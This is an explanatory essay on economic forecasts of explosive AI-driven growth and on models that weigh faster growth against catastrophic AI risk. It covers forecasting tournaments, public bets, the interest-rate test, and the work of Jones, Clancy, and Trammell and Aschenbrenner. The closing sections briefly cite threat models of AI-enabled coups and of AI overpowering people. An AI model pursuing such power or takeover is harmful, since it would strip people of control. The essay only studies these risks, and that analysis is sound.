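| Median forecast of growth above 15% before 2100 | Before the discussion | After |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 5% | 2.5% |
| AI experts | 25% | 25% |

The discussion widened the gap from fivefold to tenfold. The institute later had 22 people who disagreed about AI spend 20 to 80 hours each on the other side's arguments, and their forecasts didn't converge either.

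The same tournament asked about human extinction. According to the institute's 2023 report, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause it by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert at 3%. The experts' figure was about eight times as high, a ratio similar to the one for growth. People who think AI will be extremely powerful may consider both outcomes more likely, and may also be more likely to become AI experts, so the similarity doesn't show that one belief caused the other.

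Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolved within a year or two. Nobody has a comparable record on events many decades away, so it isn't clear how well their skill applies to such questions. AI experts know the technology better, but their expertise isn't in economic growth. The tournament also took place before ChatGPT came out, so its forecasts are a poor guide to what either group believes now.

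Forecasters seem to agree more about the next few years. EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reports that in 2026 about 80% of each group the institute asked thought the world would not have changed very much by the end of 2030. The $44 trillion is Jack Clark's estimate of what could happen under conditions resembling a technological singularity. Reaching that from $32 trillion would take growth of roughly 8% a year for four years, which is still well short of explosive growth.

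### What the published forecasts have in common

Economists and AI companies have also published many growth forecasts. Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) collects 14 studies from March 2023 to September 2025. The table shows nine of them, ordered from the lowest forecast to the highest.

| Forecast | Extra growth per year, in points | What it assumes or covers |
|---|---|---|
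| Acemoglu | 0.07 | AI affects 4.6% of tasks within ten years |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | 0.15 | Adoption follows past technologies |
| International Monetary Fund (IMF) | 0.2 | Europe, over five years |
| OECD, 2025 | 0.4–1.3 | Countries where AI affects many jobs |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 | The ten years after widespread adoption |
| Bank for International Settlements (BIS) | 2.5 | Productivity gains also raise investment |
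| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | 2.8 | AI helps office workers and speeds up innovation |
| Korinek and Suh | 18 | AI can do all human work within 20 years |
| Epoch AI's GATE | 30 | Default settings, by 2035 |

The last two figures are total growth rates, so the extra growth is a few percentage points lower. Some of the other figures measure productivity and some measure GDP.

Several of these studies share their inputs, so the agreement among the low forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks. The IMF used Acemoglu's method with almost the same numbers, but over five years instead of ten. Penn Wharton used the same study as Acemoglu to estimate how many tasks are profitable to automate. The BIS based its assumed productivity gain on Goldman Sachs and Baily and his co-authors. If Acemoglu's main inputs are too low, at least three of the forecasts are too low for the same reason.

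The highest forecasts are also less firm than they seem. Ege Erdil, the lead author of GATE, said he didn't personally expect American growth to average 30% over the next ten years. Anton Korinek co-wrote both the 2.8-point forecast and the 18-point one. The first assumes that AI makes office workers 30% more productive, and the second assumes that AI takes over all work, after which wages fall by about 85%. Much of the spread between forecasts therefore comes from different assumptions about what AI will be able to do, and would remain even if everyone used the same economic model.

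Some people in the industry do seem to personally believe the high forecasts. Moll and Imas cite Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote that growth could reach 30% a year or more within the decade, and Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, who advised people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas take this to mean growth of 100% a year, but Douglas may have meant slower doublings, since an economy growing 15% a year doubles every five years.

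### Bets on explosive growth

Forecasters face no penalty if their predictions for 2100 are wrong. In August 2026 Benjamin Moll offered on X to bet against explosive growth, and within two days he had agreed terms with William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism. Three other people joined the bet.

Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if inflation-adjusted American GDP per person rises by at least 15% within a year at any time up to the end of 2033. MacAskill staked $10,000 against $40,000 from Moll. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each staked $25,000, and Andrew Ho staked $100,000 against each of them. In total, MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against $240,000.

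The parties tried to make sure that only an unprecedented boom would count. GDP per person has to be 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier, so a recovery from a recession isn't enough. If GDP per person fell from 100 to 90 and then rebounded to 104, it would have grown by almost 16% but would be only 4% above the old peak. The population figure includes only human beings, even if official statistics someday count AI systems too. Otherwise, adding a billion AI workers to the population could make GDP per person fall sharply during a boom.

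If growth comes out between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties will wait for the government's third estimate. This could matter, because in Anthropic's extreme scenario, by Korinek and colleagues, GDP grows by 15.4% in the year to the start of 2030. After allowing for population growth of up to half a per cent a year, that would be almost exactly at the bet's threshold. MacAskill's side therefore needs growth about as fast as in that scenario, though it can come almost four years later.

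All amounts rise with consumer prices. Nobody has put money aside, so the bet depends on the parties' honour and reputations. If MacAskill wins, Moll will give the $40,000 to a charity of MacAskill's choice that works on AI safety or other existential risks.

Later reports describe a larger bet at the same odds. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026), which relies on the economist Arnold Kling, puts Moll's stake at $80,000 against $20,000. It also names the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on MacAskill's side and Robin Hanson on Moll's. The August document gives the smaller stakes and mentions neither Patel nor Hanson.

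At 4:1, someone who bets a dollar on fast growth gains four if it happens and loses one if it doesn't. With a probability of $p$, the expected gain is

$$4p - (1-p) = 5p - 1$$

which is positive if $p$ is above 20%. If both sides care only about the money, then MacAskill's probability must be above 20% and Moll's below it. The bet doesn't show how far above or below. Moll considers even 10% growth extremely unlikely, so his own figure is probably far below 20%. MacAskill could believe 25% or 75%.

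Even these limits aren't firm, because money may be worth less in a boom. If explosive growth made everyone so much richer that a dollar mattered half as much to them, winning $40,000 would feel like winning $20,000 does now, and MacAskill should take the bet only if he thinks explosive growth is more than 33% likely. But losing $40,000 would also hurt Moll half as much, so he could accept the bet even if he thought the probability of explosive growth was as high as 33%. Some people also bet to draw attention to their views, which makes it even harder to infer their beliefs from the odds they accept.

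Earlier bets had the same odds. In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett bet Ted Sanders that world output or energy use would rise by 30% in a single year before 2043. He then made a similar bet with Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University. In *Explosive Growth Bet*, published on Bet On It, Caplan gives the terms and says he hopes to lose.

| Bettors (for / against) | What has to happen | By | Stakes (for / against) |
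|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett / Sanders | World output or energy use 30% above its previous yearly peak | Start of 2043 | $1,000 / $4,000 |
| Barnett / Caplan | World output 30% above its previous yearly peak | Start of 2043 | $500 / $2,000 |
| MacAskill and others / Moll and others | US GDP per person 15% above its previous peak | End of 2033 | $60,000 / $240,000 |

The stakes in the 2023 bets are shares of an index fund, bought at July 2023 prices. Caplan explained that $2,000 would be a trivial sum in 2043 if Barnett was right. Shares partly solve the problem of money losing its value in a boom, because they might rise with the economy.

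Caplan expects hundreds of bottlenecks and considers the political ones the worst. He asks how the world economy could grow explosively when it takes a decade to get the permits for a building. He adds that if AI became good at persuading regulators, the regulators could ask AI how to resist. But he admitted that he would probably lose an earlier bet with Barnett about AI's abilities. Like many later sceptics, he had to separate his doubts about growth from his doubts about the technology.

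The 2023 and 2026 bets are about very different events, so it is very unlikely that each has a 20% chance of happening. Sanders thought losing was very unlikely. The odds look more like a round number both sides could accept than an estimate of probability.

In Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, the economist Alex Tabarrok, who writes the blog with Cowen, sided with Moll but thought both sides were sincere. The bet will provide good evidence about the next seven years but very little about the rest of the century, since someone who expected an explosion in the 2040s would also have good reason to bet with Moll.

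### The interest-rate test

A few bettors can't show what people with large fortunes believe. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed looking at interest rates instead. Halperin explained the idea to the economists Benzell and Fradkin on their podcast, in the episode *Basil Halperin*. He would have preferred a betting market on the arrival of advanced AI, but the best he could find was one on a demanding version of the Turing test.

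If you knew that you would be very rich next year, you would have little reason to save now. If you knew that everyone would be dead, you would have no reason at all. In either case people would save less, and borrowers would have to offer more interest to attract their money. Expecting either an economic explosion or extinction should therefore raise real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. A standard approximation is

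$$r \approx d + m + \gamma g$$

where $r$ is the real interest rate, $d$ is people's impatience, $m$ is the chance of dying in a given year and $g$ is the growth they expect in their consumption. $\gamma$ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If it is 1, a person who becomes twice as rich values an extra dollar half as much.

With $d$ at 1%, $\gamma$ at 1 and no risk of death, 2% growth gives a real interest rate of 3%. If everyone were sure of 30% growth, the rate would be 31%. If they expected 2% growth and a 10% chance of extinction each year, the rate would be about 13%.

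Few people are sure of either outcome, so the next table shows what the ten-year rate would be if investors gave one of them some probability and otherwise expected 2% growth. In the boom, growth is 2% for five years and 30% for the next five.

| Probability that investors give the outcome | Ten-year real rate if the outcome is a boom | If it is extinction within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
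| 10% | 3.8% | 4.1% |
| 20% | 4.6% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 7.6% | 10.4% |
| 100% | 16.3% | No rate is high enough |

At the time of the interview, the American government paid a real rate of about 1.8% on ten-year bonds and 2.6% on thirty-year bonds. Halperin called the ten-year rate normal for the past 25 years and the thirty-year rate slightly high. Both had risen by two or three percentage points since the pandemic, when long-term real rates were negative, but he thought AI had little to do with it. Another increase of one percentage point would surprise and interest him. In the table, an increase of that size corresponds to a probability between 9% and 13%.

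These rates are strong evidence that investors as a group don't expect explosive growth or extinction within ten years, but much weaker evidence against a 5% or 10% chance of either. Such a chance would move rates less than other factors have in the past few years, and nobody knows exactly what rates would be without AI.

Fradkin wasn't convinced, because people who are unsure whether AI will make them rich or take away their job may save more as a precaution, which pushes interest rates down. The same could happen if growth were explosive but a few people received most of the gains. Halperin agrees that economists can't predict rates precisely. He uses the test mainly as a check on people who expect one of the extreme outcomes within one to ten years.

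Benzell had at first called the test "so dumb" in a blog comment. He had been studying cases in which AI automates perhaps 60% of jobs, where heavy saving around the world could keep interest rates low. He changed his mind when he saw that the test was about growth of 30% a year, and later said that no other paper had changed his beliefs as much. His original objection still matters for milder forecasts, because growth of 5% could arrive without much of a rise in interest rates beforehand.

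It is also unclear whose beliefs interest rates reflect. Halperin thinks they reflect roughly an average of beliefs weighted by wealth, so a few thousand AI researchers who expect an explosion would barely affect rates, even if they are right. Fradkin suspects that most investors would come to expect 30% growth only after seeing signs elsewhere, such as enormous spending on data centres. Interest rates would then rise before the explosion but after other warnings.

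The test also can't distinguish expectations of a boom from expectations of extinction, because both raise interest rates. Cowen has challenged people who worry about AI to turn their fears into investment advice. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, replies that the advice he has heard from them is mostly optimistic, such as to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. They expect AI to transform the world and also see some chance that it will kill everyone. Investors can profit only from the first belief, because no one would survive extinction to collect. So someone who is very alarmed about AI may buy the same shares as someone who isn't alarmed at all.

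### Why the arguments don't persuade

In August 2026 Clancy, who still counted himself a sceptic, tried to explain in Asterisk why three years of debate had changed so few minds. He argues that the arguments on both sides are weak, and that weak evidence shouldn't move people far from the beliefs they started with. He thinks those beliefs come from a lifetime of experience, almost none of it about AI.

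He gives Jones and Tonetti's model as an example. Growth in the model rises above 20% under some assumptions and stays ordinary under others. Someone who already finds the second set of assumptions more plausible can accept everything in the paper without changing their forecast.

The tournament's medians show how strong an argument would have to be to close the gap between forecasters. Suppose one person thinks explosive growth is 2.5% likely, another thinks it is 25% likely, and both hear an argument that should double the odds. The first moves to about 5% and the second to 40%. Both have responded in the same way, but the gap between them has grown from 22.5 to about 35 percentage points. Raising the first person's probability to 25% would take evidence 13 times as likely in a world heading for explosive growth as in one that isn't. The economic models don't provide evidence nearly that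 strong, since they can produce either outcome.

This explains the experts' unchanged median better than the superforecasters', which halved after they heard the arguments. Either something in the discussion persuaded them or they moved towards one another. The two starting beliefs also needn't be equally good. Clancy's rests on more than a century of American growth at about 2% a year, and Besiroglu's on accelerations over ten thousand years. The data behind Clancy's are much more accurate, but only Besiroglu's include periods when the supply of labour grew with output, as he expects it to with AI.

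## How economic models weigh faster growth against catastrophic risk

A growth forecast doesn't settle how cautious to be about AI. Suppose two people think there is a 1% chance each year that AI will kill everyone. One expects AI to add half a percentage point to yearly growth, and the other expects it to make the economy grow by 30% a year. Both would lose the same amount in a catastrophe, but the second has far more to gain. If they simply weigh possible gains against possible losses, the second should be more willing to run the risk.

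### When to stop a dangerous technology

Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, built a simple model of this choice, which an economics journal published the following year. AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate $g$, but each year it also has a probability $\delta$ of killing everyone. Society decides how many years, $T$, to run it. To keep the problem simple, Jones lets all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, after which the survivors' consumption stays the same forever. Society then picks the $T$ that maximises

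$$e^{-\delta T}\,u(c), \qquad c = e^{gT}$$

The first factor is the probability that humanity survives. Consumption per person, $c$, starts at 1, and $u(c)$ is a person's well-being, with zero for the dead. Jones uses a standard utility function:

$$u(c) = \bar u + \log c \ \ (\gamma = 1), \qquad u(c) = \bar u + \frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma} \ \ (\gamma > 1)$$

As in the interest-rate formula, $\gamma$ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The constant $\bar u$ makes the utility of being alive higher than that of being dead.

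Let $v(c)$ be the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Running the AI a little longer is worth it as long as $\delta v(c)$, the expected loss of life, is smaller than $g$, the gain in consumption. Society should therefore stop when

$$v(c) = \frac{u(c)}{u'(c)\,c} = \frac{g}{\delta}$$

Jones values a year of an American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times yearly consumption of $40,000, so $v$ starts at 6. This ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and need extra money less.

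In his main example, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, so society stops when $v$ reaches 10. With logarithmic utility, $v$ is $6 + \log c$, so consumption has to rise 55-fold. That takes 40 years, over which the total risk of extinction is 33%. With a $\gamma$ of 2, $v$ is $7c - 1$, which reaches 10 once consumption has risen by 57%. That takes four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%.

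The results differ so much because well-being has a ceiling in the second case. With a $\gamma$ of 2, it equals $7 - 1/c$, which is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so no amount of growth could raise it by more than a sixth. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, because every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being.

### What a higher growth forecast implies

By the same condition, AI is worth starting only if the yearly risk is below $g/6$, since $v$ is 6 today. That limit is 0.08% if AI adds half a percentage point of growth, as Cowen expects, and 5% if it brings growth of 30%. Someone who expects explosive growth could therefore accept a yearly risk sixty times as high as someone who shares Cowen's forecast.

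In Jones's second model, the economy grows by 2% a year without AI, and 1% of people die each year. Society decides once whether to adopt AI, which either kills everyone immediately or brings faster growth. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth accepting. The 2.5% row applies Jones's formula to Cowen's forecast, and the 30% row applies it to the forecasts of people who expect explosive growth.

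| Yearly growth with AI | Logarithmic utility | γ = 2 | γ = 2, and AI halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 3% | 0.8% | 26% |
| 10% | 36% | 4.9% | 29% |
| 30% | 67% | 6.3% | 30% |
| Infinite at once | Anything below 100% | 7.1% | 30% |

A higher growth forecast always raises the acceptable risk, but with a $\gamma$ of 2, most of the increase comes before growth reaches 10%. At that value, people who expect AI to bring 30% growth should tolerate only slightly more risk than people who expect 10%. Jones finds the result at the bottom of the logarithmic column ($\gamma = 1$) unappealing because it would justify almost certain extinction for a small chance of infinite consumption. Economists mostly use values of $\gamma$ above 1.

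The analysis so far holds the risk fixed, which may be unrealistic. Jones thinks an AI capable of transforming living standards is also the kind of AI most likely to be dangerous. If growth and risk rise in proportion, their effects cancel out in his first model, where only the ratio $g/\delta$ matters. Growth of 1% with a yearly risk of 0.1% leads to the same total risk as growth of 10% with a yearly risk of 1%, but spreads it over ten times as many years. The AI experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament differed by similar ratios on rapid growth and on extinction, so they could favour similar policies despite their very different expectations.

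AI can become more dangerous without making the economy grow much faster. In his 2026 essay, Jones argues that weak links slow down AI's benefits but may speed up its dangers. Suppose output $Y$ depends on two tasks, $A$ and $B$, through the equation $1/Y = 1/A + 1/B$, and both tasks start at 2. A tenfold increase in $A$ raises output from 1 to 1.8, whereas cutting $A$ to a tenth lowers output to 0.18. An AI that is superhuman at programming might therefore add little to growth, yet a criminal could use it to cripple the financial system. Someone who expects weak links to keep growth slow should therefore be more cautious about AI than someone who expects a boom, because they expect smaller benefits but much the same danger.

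### Longer lives and later generations

The last column of the table assumes that AI also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Even without any extra growth, that would justify a 26% risk of extinction. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. A person also loses the same thing by dying of cancer as by dying in an AI catastrophe, so a large fall in ordinary deaths can make up for a considerable risk of extinction.

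This reasoning counts extinction as no worse than the deaths of the people alive at the time. Jones acknowledges that his model treats a 10% chance of everyone dying the same as the certain death of 10% of the population. Longtermists would also count the loss of all later generations.

In the model, the effect of giving those generations more weight depends on whether AI lengthens lives. If AI brings infinite consumption but doesn't lengthen lives, putting much more weight on the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% with a $\gamma$ of 2. With no discounting, it falls to zero. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because every later generation lives longer too. Part of this rise comes from assuming that the birth rate stays the same, so that fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. Jones shows that even with a fixed number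 of births each year, doubling everyone's lifespan would justify a risk of up to 50%.

This is a weak argument for hurrying, because it compares using AI now only with never using it. Jones points out that it might be better to wait until the technology is safer. Suppose that waiting 20 years would lower the risk from 10% to 5%. That reduction is worth 50,000 years to someone who counts a million years of future human life, so a 20-year delay hardly matters. If they count only the next 50 years, it is worth two and a half years, which may not justify delaying better medicine for so long. People who agree about growth and risk can therefore still disagree about a pause.

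The acceptable risk also depends on income. With a $\gamma$ of 2, $v$ is 6 for the average American and 2.5 for someone who consumes half as much. If AI brought 10% growth, the average American should accept a yearly risk of up to 1.7%, and the poorer person up to 4%. But they may not be the ones who decide. In an article from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, Jones warns that the entrepreneurs designing AI "may not have the average person's risk tolerance".

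### Clancy's pause on science

Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, asked whether faster science is worth the dangers it creates. He focused mainly on engineered viruses and left out the dangers of AI because AI companies make most of their progress outside the academic institutions he studied. In his model, science either continues as usual or stops for one year. The pause delays new medicines and inventions, but also a "time of perils" in which small groups can make deadly viruses.

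He introduces the model with a parent who cares about a child and a grandchild. An extra year of perils gives each of them an extra probability $d$ of dying. A year of science eventually raises the grandchild's income by 0.25%, which Clancy counts as a 0.125% improvement in lifetime well-being, and better health adds 0.261%. The costs and benefits balance when

$$2d = 0.125\% + 0.261\%$$

so the pause is worthwhile only if $d$ is above about 0.19% a year.

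The full model adds realistic delays. Clancy estimates that a discovery takes 20 years to become a useful technology and another 54 years to reach the average person, while a virus could spread around the world within months. With these delays, the break-even risk falls to 0.13% to 0.15% a year. For comparison, covid-19 raised the chance of dying in 2021 by about 0.1%.

To estimate the actual danger, Clancy used answers from the 2022 forecasting tournament, and assumed that the perils would begin in about 2038.

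| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extra risk of dying per year | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Extra risk of extinction per year | 0.00016% | 0.023% |
| Value of the long-run future above which pausing is better | 19,000–91,000 years | 95–470 years |

Superforecasters and experts both estimate a risk of dying far below the break-even level. In the version with the more realistic health assumptions, a dollar spent on science does about 68 times as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 a year if the superforecasters are right, and 48 times as much if the experts are right.

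Including the risk of extinction changes the result of Clancy's analysis. His main calculation assumes a 2% chance each year that the world changes so much that past trends stop being a useful guide, mostly because of transformative AI. He ignores everything after such a change. In the interview *Matt Clancy on whether science is good*, he explains that he cares about people in the distant future but has no idea whether today's policies would help or hurt them. Extinction is an exception because it would certainly prevent those people from existing.

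He therefore calculated how valuable the future beyond that change would have to be for the pause to be better. The last row of the table gives this value in years of the world's present well-being. On the experts' figures, someone who thinks humanity has more than about 500 good years ahead should prefer the pause, but on the superforecasters' figures the threshold is tens of thousands of years.

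In Jones's model, society can get explosive growth only by accepting the risk from AI. In Clancy's model, that growth could come later anyway, provided that engineered viruses don't end civilisation first. Anyone who expects AI to create an extremely prosperous future therefore has a stronger reason to avoid other catastrophes in the meantime. So a high growth forecast can make a person more willing to take risks with AI but more cautious about biology.

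Clancy thinks there is only about a 6% chance that extinction risk makes faster science a mistake. He gives the experts, rather than the superforecasters, a 25% chance of being right. If they are, he sees a 50% chance that further discoveries still affect the risk, which they might not if the dangerous knowledge is already public, and a 50% chance that faster science can't also bring solutions sooner. He prefers the superforecasters partly because the people most worried about AI also gave much higher probabilities to natural disasters such as asteroid impacts, which suggests a general pessimism.

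Clancy admits that a 6% chance could still decide the matter for someone who puts an enormous value on the future. He is reluctant to rely on a calculation so far outside experience, and recommends separate funding for speeding up science and for protecting against its dangers. Economists usually recommend something similar for climate change, subsidising clean energy without trying to stop growth. Clancy's approach works only if governments can reduce the dangers without slowing science as a whole.

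### Getting through the danger sooner

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster technological progress can make humanity more likely to survive. They begin with dangers that come from technologies people already have, such as nuclear weapons. Let $A$ be the level of technology and $\delta(A)$ the yearly risk at that level. The probability of surviving forever is $e^{-X}$, where

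$$X = \int \delta(A)\,dt = \int \frac{\delta(A)}{dA/dt}\,dA$$

The speed of progress, $dA/dt$, is in the denominator because faster progress means less time at each dangerous level. For example, suppose humanity would reach safety after 50 years of ordinary progress and faces a risk of 0.1% a year until then. The total risk is about 5%, and doubling the speed of progress cuts it to about 2.5%. If progress stopped, the yearly risk would continue indefinitely, and humanity would have an even chance of surviving 700 years.

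But the argument works only if the yearly risk eventually falls towards zero. If it doesn't, a catastrophe is certain sooner or later, and a temporary burst of growth can't prevent it.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect the risk to fall because richer societies can afford more safety. In their model, people consume a share $x$ of what technology makes possible and give up the rest to reduce the danger:

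$$C = Ax, \qquad \delta = \bar\delta A^{\alpha}x^{\beta}$$

Better technology raises the danger if $x$ stays the same. A poor society consumes everything because it badly needs to. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and their future more, so they lower $x$. The yearly risk rises and then falls, as some economists believe pollution does when countries develop. The risk falls fast enough for lasting survival only if $\gamma$ is above 1. This same assumption, which makes Jones's society refuse large gambles, leads this society to spend heavily on safety.

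In one illustration, the yearly risk is 0.1% today and peaks around the middle of the century, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving from now on. Jumping ahead by ten years of technological progress would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. This gain could easily become a loss if the extra growth came from an unusually dangerous technology.

Open Philanthropy and the Centre for Effective Altruism supported this research, so the movement's money has also paid for an argument in favour of faster growth. Writers who favour progress have welcomed the argument. Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) calls the latest version "self-recommending", and Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration*, a newsletter essay, uses the argument to present faster AI development as a solution to AI risk. That goes further than Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who say their result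 doesn't count against regulating risky technologies, because growth lowers risk in their model largely by bringing about strict regulation sooner.

### When speed is the danger

AI may be most dangerous when developers build a new system whose behaviour nobody yet understands. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this transition risk, and model it as proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power $\zeta$. Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly risk by $2^{\zeta}$ but halves the number of years needed to make the same progress, so the total risk is multiplied by $2^{\zeta-1}$. If $\zeta$ is 1, speed doesn't affect the total because each discovery carries the same risk whenever it arrives. If $\zeta$ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the total, perhaps because people have less time to learn from one system before they build the next.

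Existing technologies and new ones probably both pose risks. Suppose that at today's speed, existing technologies contribute 4 percentage points of risk before humanity reaches safety, new ones contribute 1 point, and $\zeta$ is 2.

| Speed of progress (today = 1) | Risk from existing technologies | Risk from new technologies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 points | 0.5 points | 8.5 points |
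| 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 10 | 10.4 |

In this invented example, doubling the speed of progress makes people safer, but a tenfold increase makes them much less safe. An argument for raising growth from 2% to 4% therefore doesn't necessarily support growth of 30%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) make a similar distinction in the newest version of their paper. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is usually above zero and may be high. Faster progress avoids a trade-off between consumption and safety only below that rate.

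Good policy could offset some of the danger of faster progress. In the 2024 model, faster progress can reduce total risk even when $\zeta$ is above 1, because people respond with more safety measures. But that result relies on one measure protecting against many experiments at once, as when monitoring sewage for new viruses detects a leak from any laboratory. It doesn't apply to measures like protective equipment, which each laboratory needs for itself.

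Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies the same distinction to an AI company. A company that develops its models more slowly still takes the same risky steps, and it spends more months operating each dangerous model. The delay helps only if researchers use the time to make later models safer. Gan's main scenario borrows from an AI Futures Project example in which full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe over 18 months. If the company first put all its computing power into safety research and then resumed development, the risk could fall to 8%, and customers would lose about 13% of the value of its services over five years.

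That plan must keep the danger below about 1% a month and delay no stage of development by more than a year. No plan can do both if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, and nobody has measured how productive it is. The monthly limit is also very loose by Jones's standard. It adds up to more than 11% a year, which his first model would justify only if AI made consumption grow by over 70% a year. But Jones's society can stop, whereas the AI Futures Project also wants to keep a rival from taking the lead.

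Competition is a problem for all the models in which a single planner decides. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's first draft, a commenter objected that even rich countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that the danger depends partly on market structure and on the institutions that influence how companies balance speed against safety. If competition keeps people from spending more on safety as they get richer, growth could increase the danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety policy improves on a fixed schedule and faster technological progress lowers the chance of lasting survival to zero.

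The models also depend on probabilities that nobody can measure. Jones calls his yearly risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up". In his model, with logarithmic utility and growth of 10%, society should run the AI for 40 years if the risk is 1% and never start if it is 2%. The two groups of forecasters in Clancy's model give yearly extinction risks that differ by a factor of more than 140. Disagreements that large can easily outweigh the effect of a growth forecast, since with a $\gamma$ of 2, replacing Cowen's forecast with explosive growth raises the acceptable one-time risk about eightfold.

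## How far growth forecasts explain the difference in alarm

In models that weigh growth against risk, someone who expects explosive growth should accept a greater risk to get it than someone who expects an extra half a percentage point of growth a year. Yet many who expect explosive growth are also among the most alarmed about AI. Growth forecasts can explain this only if faster growth makes a catastrophe more likely, or if some deeper belief leads people to expect both.

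### What each side has said since 2022

Cowen has mostly responded to people who fear AI by asking them for better arguments. On the podcast *EconTalk* in 2023, he challenged Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that superhuman AI would kill everyone, to produce a mathematical model of the danger. *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk* records that he extended the challenge to effective altruists working on AI. He later challenged people who fear AI to turn their fears into investment advice.

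Cowen also opposes slowing AI down. In the March 2026 column *How to Lose the AI Arms Race*, Cowen argues that it is tempting for the government to slow AI, but that America's enemies won't slow theirs. Cowen answered "Not much" when a friend asked that summer what could stop or significantly slow AI's advance.

Crawford is more worried than Cowen, though he won't put a number on it. In *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!* (2024), he debates the differences between the movements with Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, who shares an office with much of Berkeley's AI safety community. They agree that AI creates risks that people should work to reduce. Crawford wants companies to test models before release, monitor them afterwards and plan safeguards in advance. He also wants better defences against pandemics and cyberattacks, whether or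 not AI causes them. But he opposes creating an agency whose approval AI systems would need, licensing chips or training runs, and tracking them globally.

Other writers who favour progress are harsher. Pethokoukis, in *The economics of AI apocalypse*, warns "pro-growth" readers that some AI worriers who talk calmly of pauses and guardrails are serious pessimists who want to end AI development altogether. In autumn 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, who is close to effective altruism, challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker, a prominent defender of the record of human progress, to a debate about AI. Pinker declined and published his reasons for thinking AI might not be so dangerous. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, called Pinker's writing on the subject "dishonorable". Pinker (2026) replied with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, a long essay that distinguishes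 AI safety from AI doom.

On the other side, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years. They want people to start preparing now for the decisions this would force on them, including those about new weapons and AI-supported dictatorships. Davidson has moved from studying growth to studying who would hold power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), he, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that a small group could use AI to seize control of a country.

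Effective altruists differ considerably in how likely they think a catastrophe is. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why*, a writer on the EA Forum describes raising an estimate from 3.38% to 17.42% within a year. The writer had initially arrived at about 37.5%, then lowered it to 3.38% to allow for bias and other factors. Collier is worried about AI but thinks her community is probably getting these numbers wrong.

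The two movements make some opposite policy demands, since a person can't both pause AI and race to build it, but their beliefs about danger aren't opposite. Crawford and Collier both want better safety testing, and both think nuclear power has been regulated too heavily. Nobody can calculate how far the movements differ in the probabilities they assign to danger, because Crawford refuses to give a probability and Cowen asks other people for a model.

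### Why faster growth might mean more danger

Fast change leaves less time to notice mistakes and correct them. The European Union took more than three years to turn its AI Act from a proposal into law, and ChatGPT came out partway through. In that time, an economy growing 3% a year becomes about a tenth larger, while one growing 30% a year more than doubles. At the faster rate, lawmakers would be writing rules for technology that had changed several times since they started. MacAskill and Moorhouse make this argument. They expect AI to speed up research much more than it speeds up the institutions that have to deal with the results.

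Forecasts of high growth and high risk may also partly describe the same event, because AI may need much the same abilities to transform an economy as to overpower people. Growth becomes explosive in most models once machines can replace workers. A would-be dictator today needs soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom might refuse to cooperate. Davidson and his co-authors worry that AI could replace those people too. Automated research could also produce weapons as readily as medicines.

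If so, whatever slows AI's benefits should also slow its harms. Narayanan and Kapoor, who call AI a normal technology, come closest to saying this. They argue that an organisation won't trust an AI system with important decisions until it has worked reliably on less important ones, which gives people a chance to catch a dangerous system. Princeton's summary of a February 2026 talk by Jones and Tonetti similarly concludes that humanity may have time to deal with AI's existential risks, because weak links may delay explosive growth by 75 years.

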